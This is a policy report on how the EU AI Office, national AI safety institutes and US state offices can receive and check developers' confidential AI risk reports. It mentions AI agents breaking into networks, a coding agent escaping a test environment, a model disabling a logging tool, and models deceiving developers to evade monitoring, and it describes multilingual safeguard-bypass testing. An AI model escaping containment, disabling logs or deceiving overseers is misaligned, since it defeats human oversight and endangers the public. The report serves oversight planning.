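Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, argues that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers of the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. All of the summer's known agent incidents came from two companies, which supports concentrating on a few developers. A reviewer who follows one developer for a year also learns what its reports usually look like and can spot changes, whereas a reviewer covering 30 companies would not know any of them well.

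One argument for wider coverage is that other developers catch up quickly. In the British hacking tests, two Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leaders. An ability that worries the Office in a closely watched American model this winter could appear by summer in a model from a company the Office has hardly spoken to. If that company publishes the weights, a recall would not reach the copies people have already downloaded. Smaller providers also break rules that matter to others, such as authors who want to know whether a company used their books.

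Concentrating on the leading developers also creates a political problem, because most of them are American. When the EU fined Google €890 million in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The AI Office would find that accusation harder to answer if it investigated only American developers. Its requests to Chinese companies help, provided it follows them up as firmly as its requests to American ones.

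The Office can partly avoid this choice because the two kinds of work need different people. Lawyers can check whether 30 companies have published a summary of their training data, and the August requests show that the Office can do this alongside its safety work. Testers are scarce, and Touzet's argument is strongest for them. The Office should have them spend most of their time on the few frontier developers, but also run a short set of capability tests on every other systemic-risk model on the market. It can test open-weight models without asking the developer for anything, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. Any model that scores close to the leaders would then get a full review, whoever made it.

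## What smaller national institutes can do

Most national bodies that study advanced AI are far smaller than the EU AI Office and have no legal power of their own over developers. Japan's institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, roughly a fifth of the AI Office's total that July. Some institutes employ their own testers, while others are mainly coordinating offices that rely on experts at universities, ministries and public laboratories. Such an office may be able to reach a country's best specialists, but it has to show them a confidential report before they can help, and the developer may have agreed to only a few readers.

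### Testers and coordinators

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside IPA, a public technology agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in its work (J-AISI, 2026). In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, and admits that its many layers of governance make a quick response difficult.

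In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the country's Cabinet Office (内閣府) wrote that AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and did not check models for backdoors. AISI mostly wrote guides for companies. Another research institute had made the Japanese-language safety data that AISI supplied to other countries, and contractors including the electronics company NEC had built a testing tool that AISI published under its own name. The Cabinet Office had some reason to be harsh, because it is also considering in the plan whether to become one of AISI's supervisors. But AISI itself says it has too few experts and is limited in what it can pay them.

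Japan has since put much more money into the institute. The plan lists ¥380 million from an earlier supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion from the one for fiscal 2025, or about $59 million at the plan's exchange rate. The new money will pay for a dedicated test system and computing power, though some goes to robotics research elsewhere. The institute should have 60 staff within about a year and 100 within three, and the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has set an eventual target of 200. Ministries were asked to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Three of those posts cover security and the rest cover administration, guidelines, surveys and foreign contacts, so the institute must still find most of its testers outside government.

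South Korea placed its institute inside ETRI, a state electronics research institute, which gives it engineers to draw on. *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that it started in 2024 with eight ETRI staff and planned to grow to about 30. The OECD notes that the country's AI Basic Act also provides for an AI safety institute, so a minister could not abolish it as easily as an office without a statute. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the institute's head expected sharply higher funding in 2026 for more testing and partnerships with groups such as Scale AI.

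Australia's institute is a branch of a government department. Ministerial briefings in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describe four teams: one watches for new risks, one tests models, one advises other agencies, and one sorts incoming requests and passes information between the institute and the rest of government. The institute has no statutory powers, but the department says it has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate and the national research agency, CSIRO.

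| | Japan | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | IPA, a public technology agency | ETRI, a state research institute | A branch of the industry department |
| Staff | About 30 in March 2026, some part-time | 8 at launch, about 30 planned | No total in the February 2026 briefing |
| Budget | ¥8.8 billion in extra money for fiscal 2025 | Due to rise sharply in 2026 | A$29.8 million over four years |
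| Testing and computing | Dedicated test system planned | Due to expand in 2026 | In-house testing due by 30 April 2026 |

According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, Australia's institute has an average budget of about A$7.5 million a year, with only A$3.5 million for the first year. The same article puts the UK institute's budget at A$120 million a year, 16 times the Australian average. Canada's institute, which like Australia's sits inside a government department, received C$50 million over five years.

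The other institutes vary widely in legal form. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. France's INESIA is a partnership of existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, rather than a new organisation. India has a small hub that works through universities and other partners. Kenya, the only African country to take part in international testing, does so through a government office.

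### Agreements without early access

Several of these governments have signed agreements with developers, but the published terms mostly concern methods. In October 2025, the Japanese institute and Anthropic agreed to share information on evaluations, develop tests and exchange views on where the technology is going. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country whose institute had an agreement with OpenAI, after the US, the UK and Japan, according to MLex (2026). That agreement covers safety tests for high-risk uses and for the Korean language. Anthropic agreed to work with the Korean institute on evaluating models and agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*. None of these descriptions includes a promise that testers will see a model before its release.

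Governments have sometimes obtained powerful models for cybersecurity. In early June 2026 the Japanese government and some Japanese banks gained access to Anthropic's Mythos to improve their cyber defences, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). In South Korea the internet security agency, KISA, gained access to the model, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* (3 June 2026). An agency that uses a model to find flaws in its own networks learns a lot about the model's abilities, but the national AI institute benefits only if the agency shares what it learns.

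Nine days later, American export controls cut off the Korean agencies and companies that had just joined the programme, according to Hong (2026), *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but no Korean official could have prevented or shortened them.

### If a confidential report arrived tomorrow

Suppose the developer in the logging example sent its hundred-page report to one of these institutes. Any competent analyst could compare page 94 with the summary and ask for the transcripts. Repeating the test 200 times would require access to the model, either in a secure facility or through a private connection to the developer, and a few weeks of engineers' time. The table estimates how much of this work each country could do, based on its institute's structure and past tests.

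| Country | Probable readers | What they could probably check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | J-AISI and its research partners | Consistency, behaviour in Japanese | Partners' different information rules |
| South Korea | The institute, with help from ETRI | Consistency, behaviour in Korean, some agent tests | Cyber specialists work in a separate agency |
| Australia | The testing team and the Signals Directorate | Consistency, some cyber risks | Small budget and no power over the developer |
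| Singapore | The university-based institute | Behaviour in several languages, agent tests | Only another public body could act on a finding |
| Canada | The institute and outside researchers | Consistency, questions its researchers already study | Outsiders need the developer's permission to read the report |
| France | INESIA's member bodies | Cyber risks, quality of the measurements | The AI Office, not France, has the legal powers |
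| India | The hub and selected universities | Behaviour in Indian languages | Many possible readers in separate organisations |
| Kenya | A government office | Behaviour in Kiswahili | Probably needs a partner for most technical tests |

A coordinating office can avoid much of the delay in sharing a confidential disclosure by arranging access in advance. It could choose two specialists at each partner organisation, get them any clearance they need, and have them all sign the same confidentiality terms. Japan plans to use its security clearance system for this kind of work. Without these arrangements, J-AISI might spend the first weeks after receiving a report negotiating with five research organisations over who could read it.

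Australia already has a team formally responsible for routing information. But in the case of the Medicare breach, OpenAI emailed a different agency, so the institute did not receive the message and could not route it. Every agency that an AI developer might contact needs to know that the team exists.

### The joint testing exercises

Ten governments share testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India is not a member, nor is any Latin American country. The UK coordinates the Network. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025.

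It held three joint exercises in its first nine months.

| Exercise | Who led | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open-weight model, on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | UK, Singapore, Japan | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

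*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants in the second exercise. The US is not on the list. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts were either requests for private data, copyrighted material or help with violent and non-violent crime, or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. An AI model scored the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them.

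The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the type of harm. The AI judge was also less reliable in some cases than in others, so an institute that scores answers automatically could conclude that a model is safe in Telugu because the judge misread the answers. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that sounds suspicious in English may sound innocent or make little sense in another culture.

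The third exercise was mostly about how to test agents. AISI describes how the same nine members came together to align their methods, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the risks the exercise covered. An agent acts in many steps, so testers have to decide whether to score only the final result or also what the agent did on the way. For example, no money is stolen whether an agent refuses to commit a fraud or tries but cannot work the payment form, and testers can tell which happened only by reading the transcript.

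The organisers did not rank the institutes, so the joint testing exercises give only indirect evidence about skill. Only three members, including the AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The others may have lacked the engineers or preferred the other half of the exercise. Leading an exercise is also weak evidence of skill, since Japan helped to lead two, yet its government wrote a year later that its institute could not evaluate models by itself. Australia drew on CSIRO researchers for the language tests. A country can contribute good work to a joint exercise through a coordinating office whose own staff could not do the same work on a confidential model at short notice.

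The exercises also used public tests, and the first two used models that anyone could download. The exercises gave members practice in comparing results, but not in protecting a developer's secrets or agreeing on who may be told about a dangerous finding.

Since then, the published work has mostly been on standards for good testing. In February 2026, the Network issued a statement of agreed and unsettled points, described in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. According to J-AISI, one agreed point was that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. That is sensible but basic, and ten governments with such different resources may find it hard to agree on much more.

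### Why partners may be unable to share

An institute that finds a danger often cannot tell its counterparts in other countries about it. The first barrier is usually its agreement with the developer, which names one government. If British testers found that an unreleased model could shut down a common type of water pump, they might need the developer's consent before they warned Canada. The developer may worry that each additional government told about the danger will ask for the model as well.

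National security rules add a second barrier. Intelligence agencies normally let the country that supplied a secret decide who else may see it. The US, the UK, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which gives them secure channels and some shared practices. The Network's other six members are outside it. If an American agency classified a test result, Australia might receive it within days while Japan received a vague warning and Kenya heard nothing. The NCSC, for instance, learned of the weaknesses in cryptography through classified channels, which a university-based institute would not normally have.

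Export law can block exchanges even between friendly countries. Under the American order of June 2026, letting a Korean official use Mythos would have required a licence. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul in July asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. They wanted only notice that a model would become unavailable, so that agencies relying on it could prepare.

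Institutes also serve their own governments' interests. In February 2026 CAISI wrote that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. Other members presumably do the same for their own countries, though less publicly. A member may hesitate to reveal a weakness in a model that its government hopes to export.

Better drafting would remove some of these barriers. An institute can ask a developer for advance permission to warn named officials in partner countries of a serious danger, without giving details of the model. Intelligence agencies often write a shorter version of a report that they can give to people without clearance. In the example of the water pumps, the short version would name the type of pump and the repair but leave out the model, the developer and the method of attack.

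### Choices for a small country

A small institute can specialise in testing models in its own language. Nobody else has much reason to find out whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Korean, and British testers would do it badly. Developers also benefit from this testing, so they have a reason to grant access. But the worst dangers rarely depend on language. A model that can break into a power company is as dangerous to Seoul whether its instructions are in Korean or English.

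The institute could instead specialise in one risk. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia should confine its institute to national security evaluations and negotiate with American laboratories for access to their best models. It suggests that Australia bargain with its gallium, which chipmakers need, and its land and energy for data centres. Kate Conroy, who heads the Australian institute, has outlined a broader plan that includes both harms already affecting Australians and frontier risks, according to ADM+S's *Red warning light*. That plan covers more of what voters worry about, but on A$7.5 million a year it may leave only one or two people for each subject.

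Countries can pool staff. Three institutes could each lend two cyber specialists to a shared team of six, large enough to run a serious evaluation. They would have to settle which country's secrecy law applies, who hears a finding first, and what happens if one government recalls its staff partway through an evaluation. Japan and South Korea have made a cautious start. Their institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants over two days, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Institutes can compare methods at such workshops without sharing secrets, and staff who know each other's work will find it easier to run a joint test later.

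Relying on a larger partner's findings costs least, but it makes a country dependent on decisions taken elsewhere, and the partner's own access may not be secure. The White House's request in September 2026 put Britain's early access to new American models in doubt, although Britain's AI minister later confirmed that the country would keep it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. A small institute also needs some skill to use a partner's results, because it has to find out which version of the model the partner tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how much computing the testers allowed. Its staff could practise by repeating a published CAISI or British test on an open-weight model each year and explaining any difference in the score.

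An institute can hire a contractor to test models when it needs results before it can recruit its own testers. But the contractor's engineers then gain most of the experience, as NEC's presumably did in Japan, and the institute may be no better prepared for the next model. A small country is also a minor customer for a testing company whose main clients are AI developers. The institute should at least have its own staff sit with the contractor during the tests.

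### Whether every country needs its own testers

The first argument for national capacity is that it helps a country get access to models. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian member of parliament argues that Britain was able to test Mythos because it funds its institute so well, while Australia had no such opportunity and might not have been able to contribute much if it had. This is surely partly right, since developers gain little from showing a model to people who cannot find its flaws. But Britain also moved first and is home to Google DeepMind, a leading developer, so the same money might get Australia less access. And Britain's budget, 16 times larger than Australia's, did not protect it from the White House's request in September.

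National testers also know local systems. An American institute is unlikely to examine how an agent behaves inside Japan's hospital software or India's payment network. By November 2026, Japan was planning to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Japan will need people who know which of its systems use the affected software.

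One argument against having many institutes test the same model is that experts are scarce. If a full evaluation takes eight people ten weeks, ten institutes would use 800 staff-weeks, while two would use 160. The difference is a year's work for nearly 15 people, and it recurs with every important model. Ten copies of a model or ten sets of remote accounts also give thieves more targets, and the developer has to answer the same questions ten times.

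Some repetition is useful. If each team had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, two teams would both miss it 9% of the time, and three teams would all miss it about 3% of the time. Seven more teams could lower that chance by at most three percentage points. In practice they would lower it by less, because institutes that use the same public benchmarks tend to miss the same things, so adding a third team with a new method is worth more than adding eight more using the old one.

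Every government that might receive a warning needs a few people who can understand it, ask a good follow-up question and reach the right ministry the same day, but hardly any government needs a complete laboratory for biological, chemical and cyber tests. A small institute should spend most of its testing time on tests that nobody else will run, in languages or on systems that matter mainly to its own country.

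### A year's work for 20 people

An imaginary institute has 20 staff and a budget like Australia's. If each employee costs A$220,000 a year including overheads, staffing takes A$4.4 million and leaves about A$3 million for computing, secure rooms and contractors. Each person works 44 weeks a year, which gives 880 staff-weeks. The institute receives 30 confidential reports a year under agreements with developers, and it has chosen attacks on public services as its speciality. The workloads below are invented.

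| Work | Assumption | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Management, hiring and security | Three people, nearly full-time | 130 |
| Receiving and routing disclosures | Two people, so that one is always available | 88 |
| Reading confidential reports | 30 reports, four weeks each | 120 |
| Tests in the national language | 12 models, 12 weeks each | 144 |
| Tests of attacks on public services | 4 models, 40 weeks each | 160 |
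| Joint exercises with other institutes | Two a year, 30 weeks each | 60 |
| Briefing ministries and regulators | Two people | 88 |
| Reserve for incidents | About a tenth of the total | 90 |
| Total | | 880 |

Testing, including the joint exercises, takes 364 staff-weeks, or about 41% of the institute's staff time for the year. If the institute ran full evaluations instead, at 80 staff-weeks each, it could complete 11 a year with every employee working on nothing else. The earlier calculation for the AI Office assumed 48 important models and updates a year.

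An incident like the Medicare breach might occupy six people for eight weeks, or 48 staff-weeks. The institute's reserve would cover one such incident and fall only six staff-weeks short of covering two. But if two came in the same month, they would need 12 of the institute's 20 people at once. The director should therefore decide in January which work to stop first. Language tests on models already in public use are a good candidate, because delaying them by two months does less harm than leaving unread a report on a model due for release.

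Staff turnover is harder to plan for. If four people leave during the year and each post stays empty for 15 working weeks, the institute loses 60 staff-weeks, as much as it spends on joint exercises. If two of the four were its only specialists in industrial control systems, the harm would be much greater than the loss of 60 staff-weeks, and the institute might have to drop its speciality for the rest of the year. It could reduce this risk by having a third person take part in every test of these systems, which would slow the work somewhat, and by arranging in advance to borrow a specialist from a partner institute that already has the necessary clearance.

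## State offices that receive reports by law in the United States

Some American state offices have a legal right to developers' reports, while most small national institutes see only what developers agree to show them. However, few of the state offices' staff have worked on AI. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, has had a right to these reports under SB 53 since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

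### What California receives under SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It imposes its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a single incident involving a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

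An incident report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Sending more information later is optional for the developer.

Developers usually have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. In those cases they can report to any suitable police or public safety agency, so Cal OES could hear about the most urgent incidents last unless that agency passes the news on.

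Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 sets no minimum content for the summary and gives Cal OES no power to demand the full assessment or test the model. In the hypothetical case of the disabled logging tool, a developer could reduce page 94 to a line about "minor tooling faults". An analyst who found the line odd could call the company, but SB 53 would not require anyone there to send the transcripts.

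Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries of risk from internal use, and both these summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The report does not have to cover the summaries. Anonymising the incidents will be difficult because so few companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the news could probably identify an unnamed company whose coding agent had escaped, so officials may publish little more than a count.

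Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalties apply to late or missing reports, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failure to follow the company's own framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation, so a developer that reasonably but wrongly blamed its test software would not be penalized for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

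SB 53 also protects safety employees who tell the attorney general about dangers, and they can sue a developer that retaliates. An employee's report might contradict the summary that the company sent to Cal OES, so someone would have to compare the two. The law expressly lets both offices share incident reports and employees' reports with other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The attorney general's lawyers could argue that they have a specific need to know what the summaries say, and the two offices should settle that question before a case depends on it.

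### Incidents outside the definition

A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

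The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident. They injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. An agent that escapes a test environment may have deceived its developer, but the developer can argue that the escape did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report the Medicare breach. The logging incident would probably fall outside the definition too, since the model did not try to hide what it did.

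Governor Gavin Newsom tried to close this gap in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials how to widen the definition to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones, and whether outside organisations should verify the documents that developers file. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), SB 53 was the compromise that followed Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, which included outside audits and a "kill switch".

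The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further than wider reporting. They call for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of this is law yet, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

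The power to shut down a model would require far more skill from officials than SB 53 does now. An official who receives a vague incident report can currently file it and ask about it the next week. An official deciding whether to shut down a model that hospitals and banks are using would need to understand the evidence within hours, and could do great harm by shutting it down needlessly or by failing to act.

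### What Cal OES has to work with

Cal OES is large, but very little of it concerns AI. The governor's 2026–27 budget included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the office, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for grants and disaster funding. The office also runs the state's 9-1-1 system.

Cal OES receives reports under SB 53 through a secure online portal at its cybersecurity centre, according to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also use the portal, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers. The page does not give the number of reports received or of staff who read them. The law does not require an official count of incidents before the 2027 annual report.

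Cal OES shows some signs of growing expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, has since joined the office. Another co-author went to Anthropic and one of the study's advisers went to OpenAI, which suggests that the state has to compete with AI developers for such people. In August Newsom also announced an AI cyber defence programme at the same centre, according to SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026). Its specialists could help judge a report about an AI agent that broke into a company's network. They would probably be less useful for a claim about biological weapons, and their main job is to protect the state's own systems.

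Other AI duties compete for the centre's time. The governor requested two positions and $717,000 for Cal OES to write a guide to sharing information about AI security, as a different law requires. The state technology department's security office, which was asked to help, warned that its existing staff could not do this and also monitor changing AI risks, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026).

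SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, although the Carnegie study describes its approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government to verify what they say. The study acknowledges that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information on serious incidents. Two laws signed in September 2026 should help by setting standards for outside evaluators and auditors, but developers do not have to hire them. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the evaluators and until December 2027 to set up its register of auditors.

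### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed in March 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of public framework, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's.

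New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 mainly in who receives the reports. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the office write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53. If the New York office finds that summaries are too vague, it may be able to fix this with a rule instead of waiting for a new law. It can also enforce parts of the Act, while the attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk.

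The office had no reports to read under the Act in December 2026 because the duties had not begun. It is unclear how many people will work there or how much money it will have. DFS normally charges companies for the cost of supervising them. If it does the same with AI developers, the office will be less exposed to state budget cuts than Cal OES is.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start later than the rest of the law. Developers do not need a framework or an auditor until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030.

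| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Cal OES | New office in DFS | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |

The details for Illinois's incident reports come from Particle News, which described the bill as the legislature passed it.

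An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This would expose a developer that promised to test every new model for cyber risks and then skipped one, but not a developer whose framework promised very little. The state can use the audits to find broken promises without employing its own testers, though it will still need someone who can judge whether a framework promises enough.

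### Choosing where to put the office

An emergency agency is well suited to receive incident reports because it has staff on duty at night and already has contacts at hospitals, water companies and the police. Cal OES also oversees the state's system for assessing security threats, so it is used to handling sensitive warnings. But most reports under SB 53 are not urgent. Someone has to read each quarterly summary of internal risks carefully and compare it with the last one, and an emergency agency may have no staff to spare for this during a bad fire season.

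Cal OES has a mixed record at best with other complicated technology. It expected to finish a new digital 9-1-1 system by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 it had spent $456.6 million, and completion had slipped to 2030. Legislative staff found that the office's earlier updates had omitted or understated serious problems. A large construction and software project is a poor test of whether a few analysts can read risk reports, but this record gives legislators a reason to ask for more than an annual count of incidents.

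Financial supervisors have more experience reading confidential disclosures. They examine the same companies each year and know that a firm may understate its risks. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has also required the companies it licenses to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. But knowledge of banks does not help much with evaluating AI models. The RAISE Act, as Alston & Bird points out, gives DFS authority over AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, so its new office will have to hire nearly all of its AI expertise.

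The director of a specialist body would not also have to deal with wildfires or bank failures. A proposed California ballot measure describes an ambitious version. Its commission would certify companies' safety plans each year, carry out audits, issue emergency orders and sometimes delay an increase in a model's capabilities, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Fees on the companies would help pay for it. Any specialist body would need lawyers, testers and secure computers, and would recruit from the same small group of people as the federal centre and the leading developers.

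Reading the current reports is much less work. Suppose ten large developers each send four summaries a year, Cal OES also gets 20 incident reports, and each document takes one specialist two weeks, including follow-up questions. That is 120 weeks of work a year, or about three full-time people. A new commission would be excessive. Three good specialists inside the existing office would be enough, provided their managers could not reassign them to fire response.

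If New York and Illinois each received as many documents as California, the three states would together need about eight people to read much the same material. They could share a team, but SB 53 does not clearly allow it. The law lets Cal OES send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. Developers could solve this by agreeing that the states may compare their files. California's legislature could also expressly permit sharing, which would cost far less than three separate teams.

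California would have a much stronger reason to create a specialist body if it adopted the November recommendations. Testing models throughout their development and ordering emergency shutdowns would take dozens of people that neither an emergency agency nor a bank supervisor has. The state could start with a small unit at Cal OES and move it to a new body if its powers grew, which would at least keep the files and the staff who knew them.

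### Federal moves to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws and has considered doing so. While President Trump's 2025 spending bill was pending, Government Technology reported that it included a moratorium on state AI rules. The Senate later removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, according to Jones Walker. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but it could not repeal them. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would override many state AI laws for three years. Newsom wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

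SB 53 lets California give up some of its reports. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead, even if it never requires a report to California. Breaching that standard would still violate California law, but the state might have no way to discover it. New York's office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting. Before either office does so, it should get the federal recipient's written promise to send it copies.

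SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency that buys a model for secret work could therefore include a confidentiality clause that bars the developer from reporting an incident involving that model to Cal OES.

If Congress overrode SB 53, California would probably keep the reports it already had, because a federal ban on regulating developers would not normally require a state to destroy its own records. The reports' exemption from public-records law would probably survive too, because it governs how the state treats documents and places no requirements on developers. A court might disagree if Congress wrote the ban broadly, so developers would want the federal law to protect earlier filings explicitly.

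It is less certain whether the state could still use the reports. If the attorney general sued over a misleading summary from 2026, the developer would argue that the new law barred the claim. The outcome would depend on whether Congress had preserved claims about earlier conduct. Cal OES could send incident reports to the federal government because SB 53 expressly allows it, but SB 53 does not expressly allow it to send the summaries of internal risk.

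Even a temporary override would leave a lasting gap in what the state knows. If it began in early 2027 and lasted three years, Cal OES would have roughly a year of summaries and then nothing until 2030, when the models described in those summaries would be long out of use. SB 53's requirement that developers keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years might also lapse. California could reduce the loss by asking developers now to keep those versions voluntarily, and by having its specialists write down what they have learned from each company before they move to other work.
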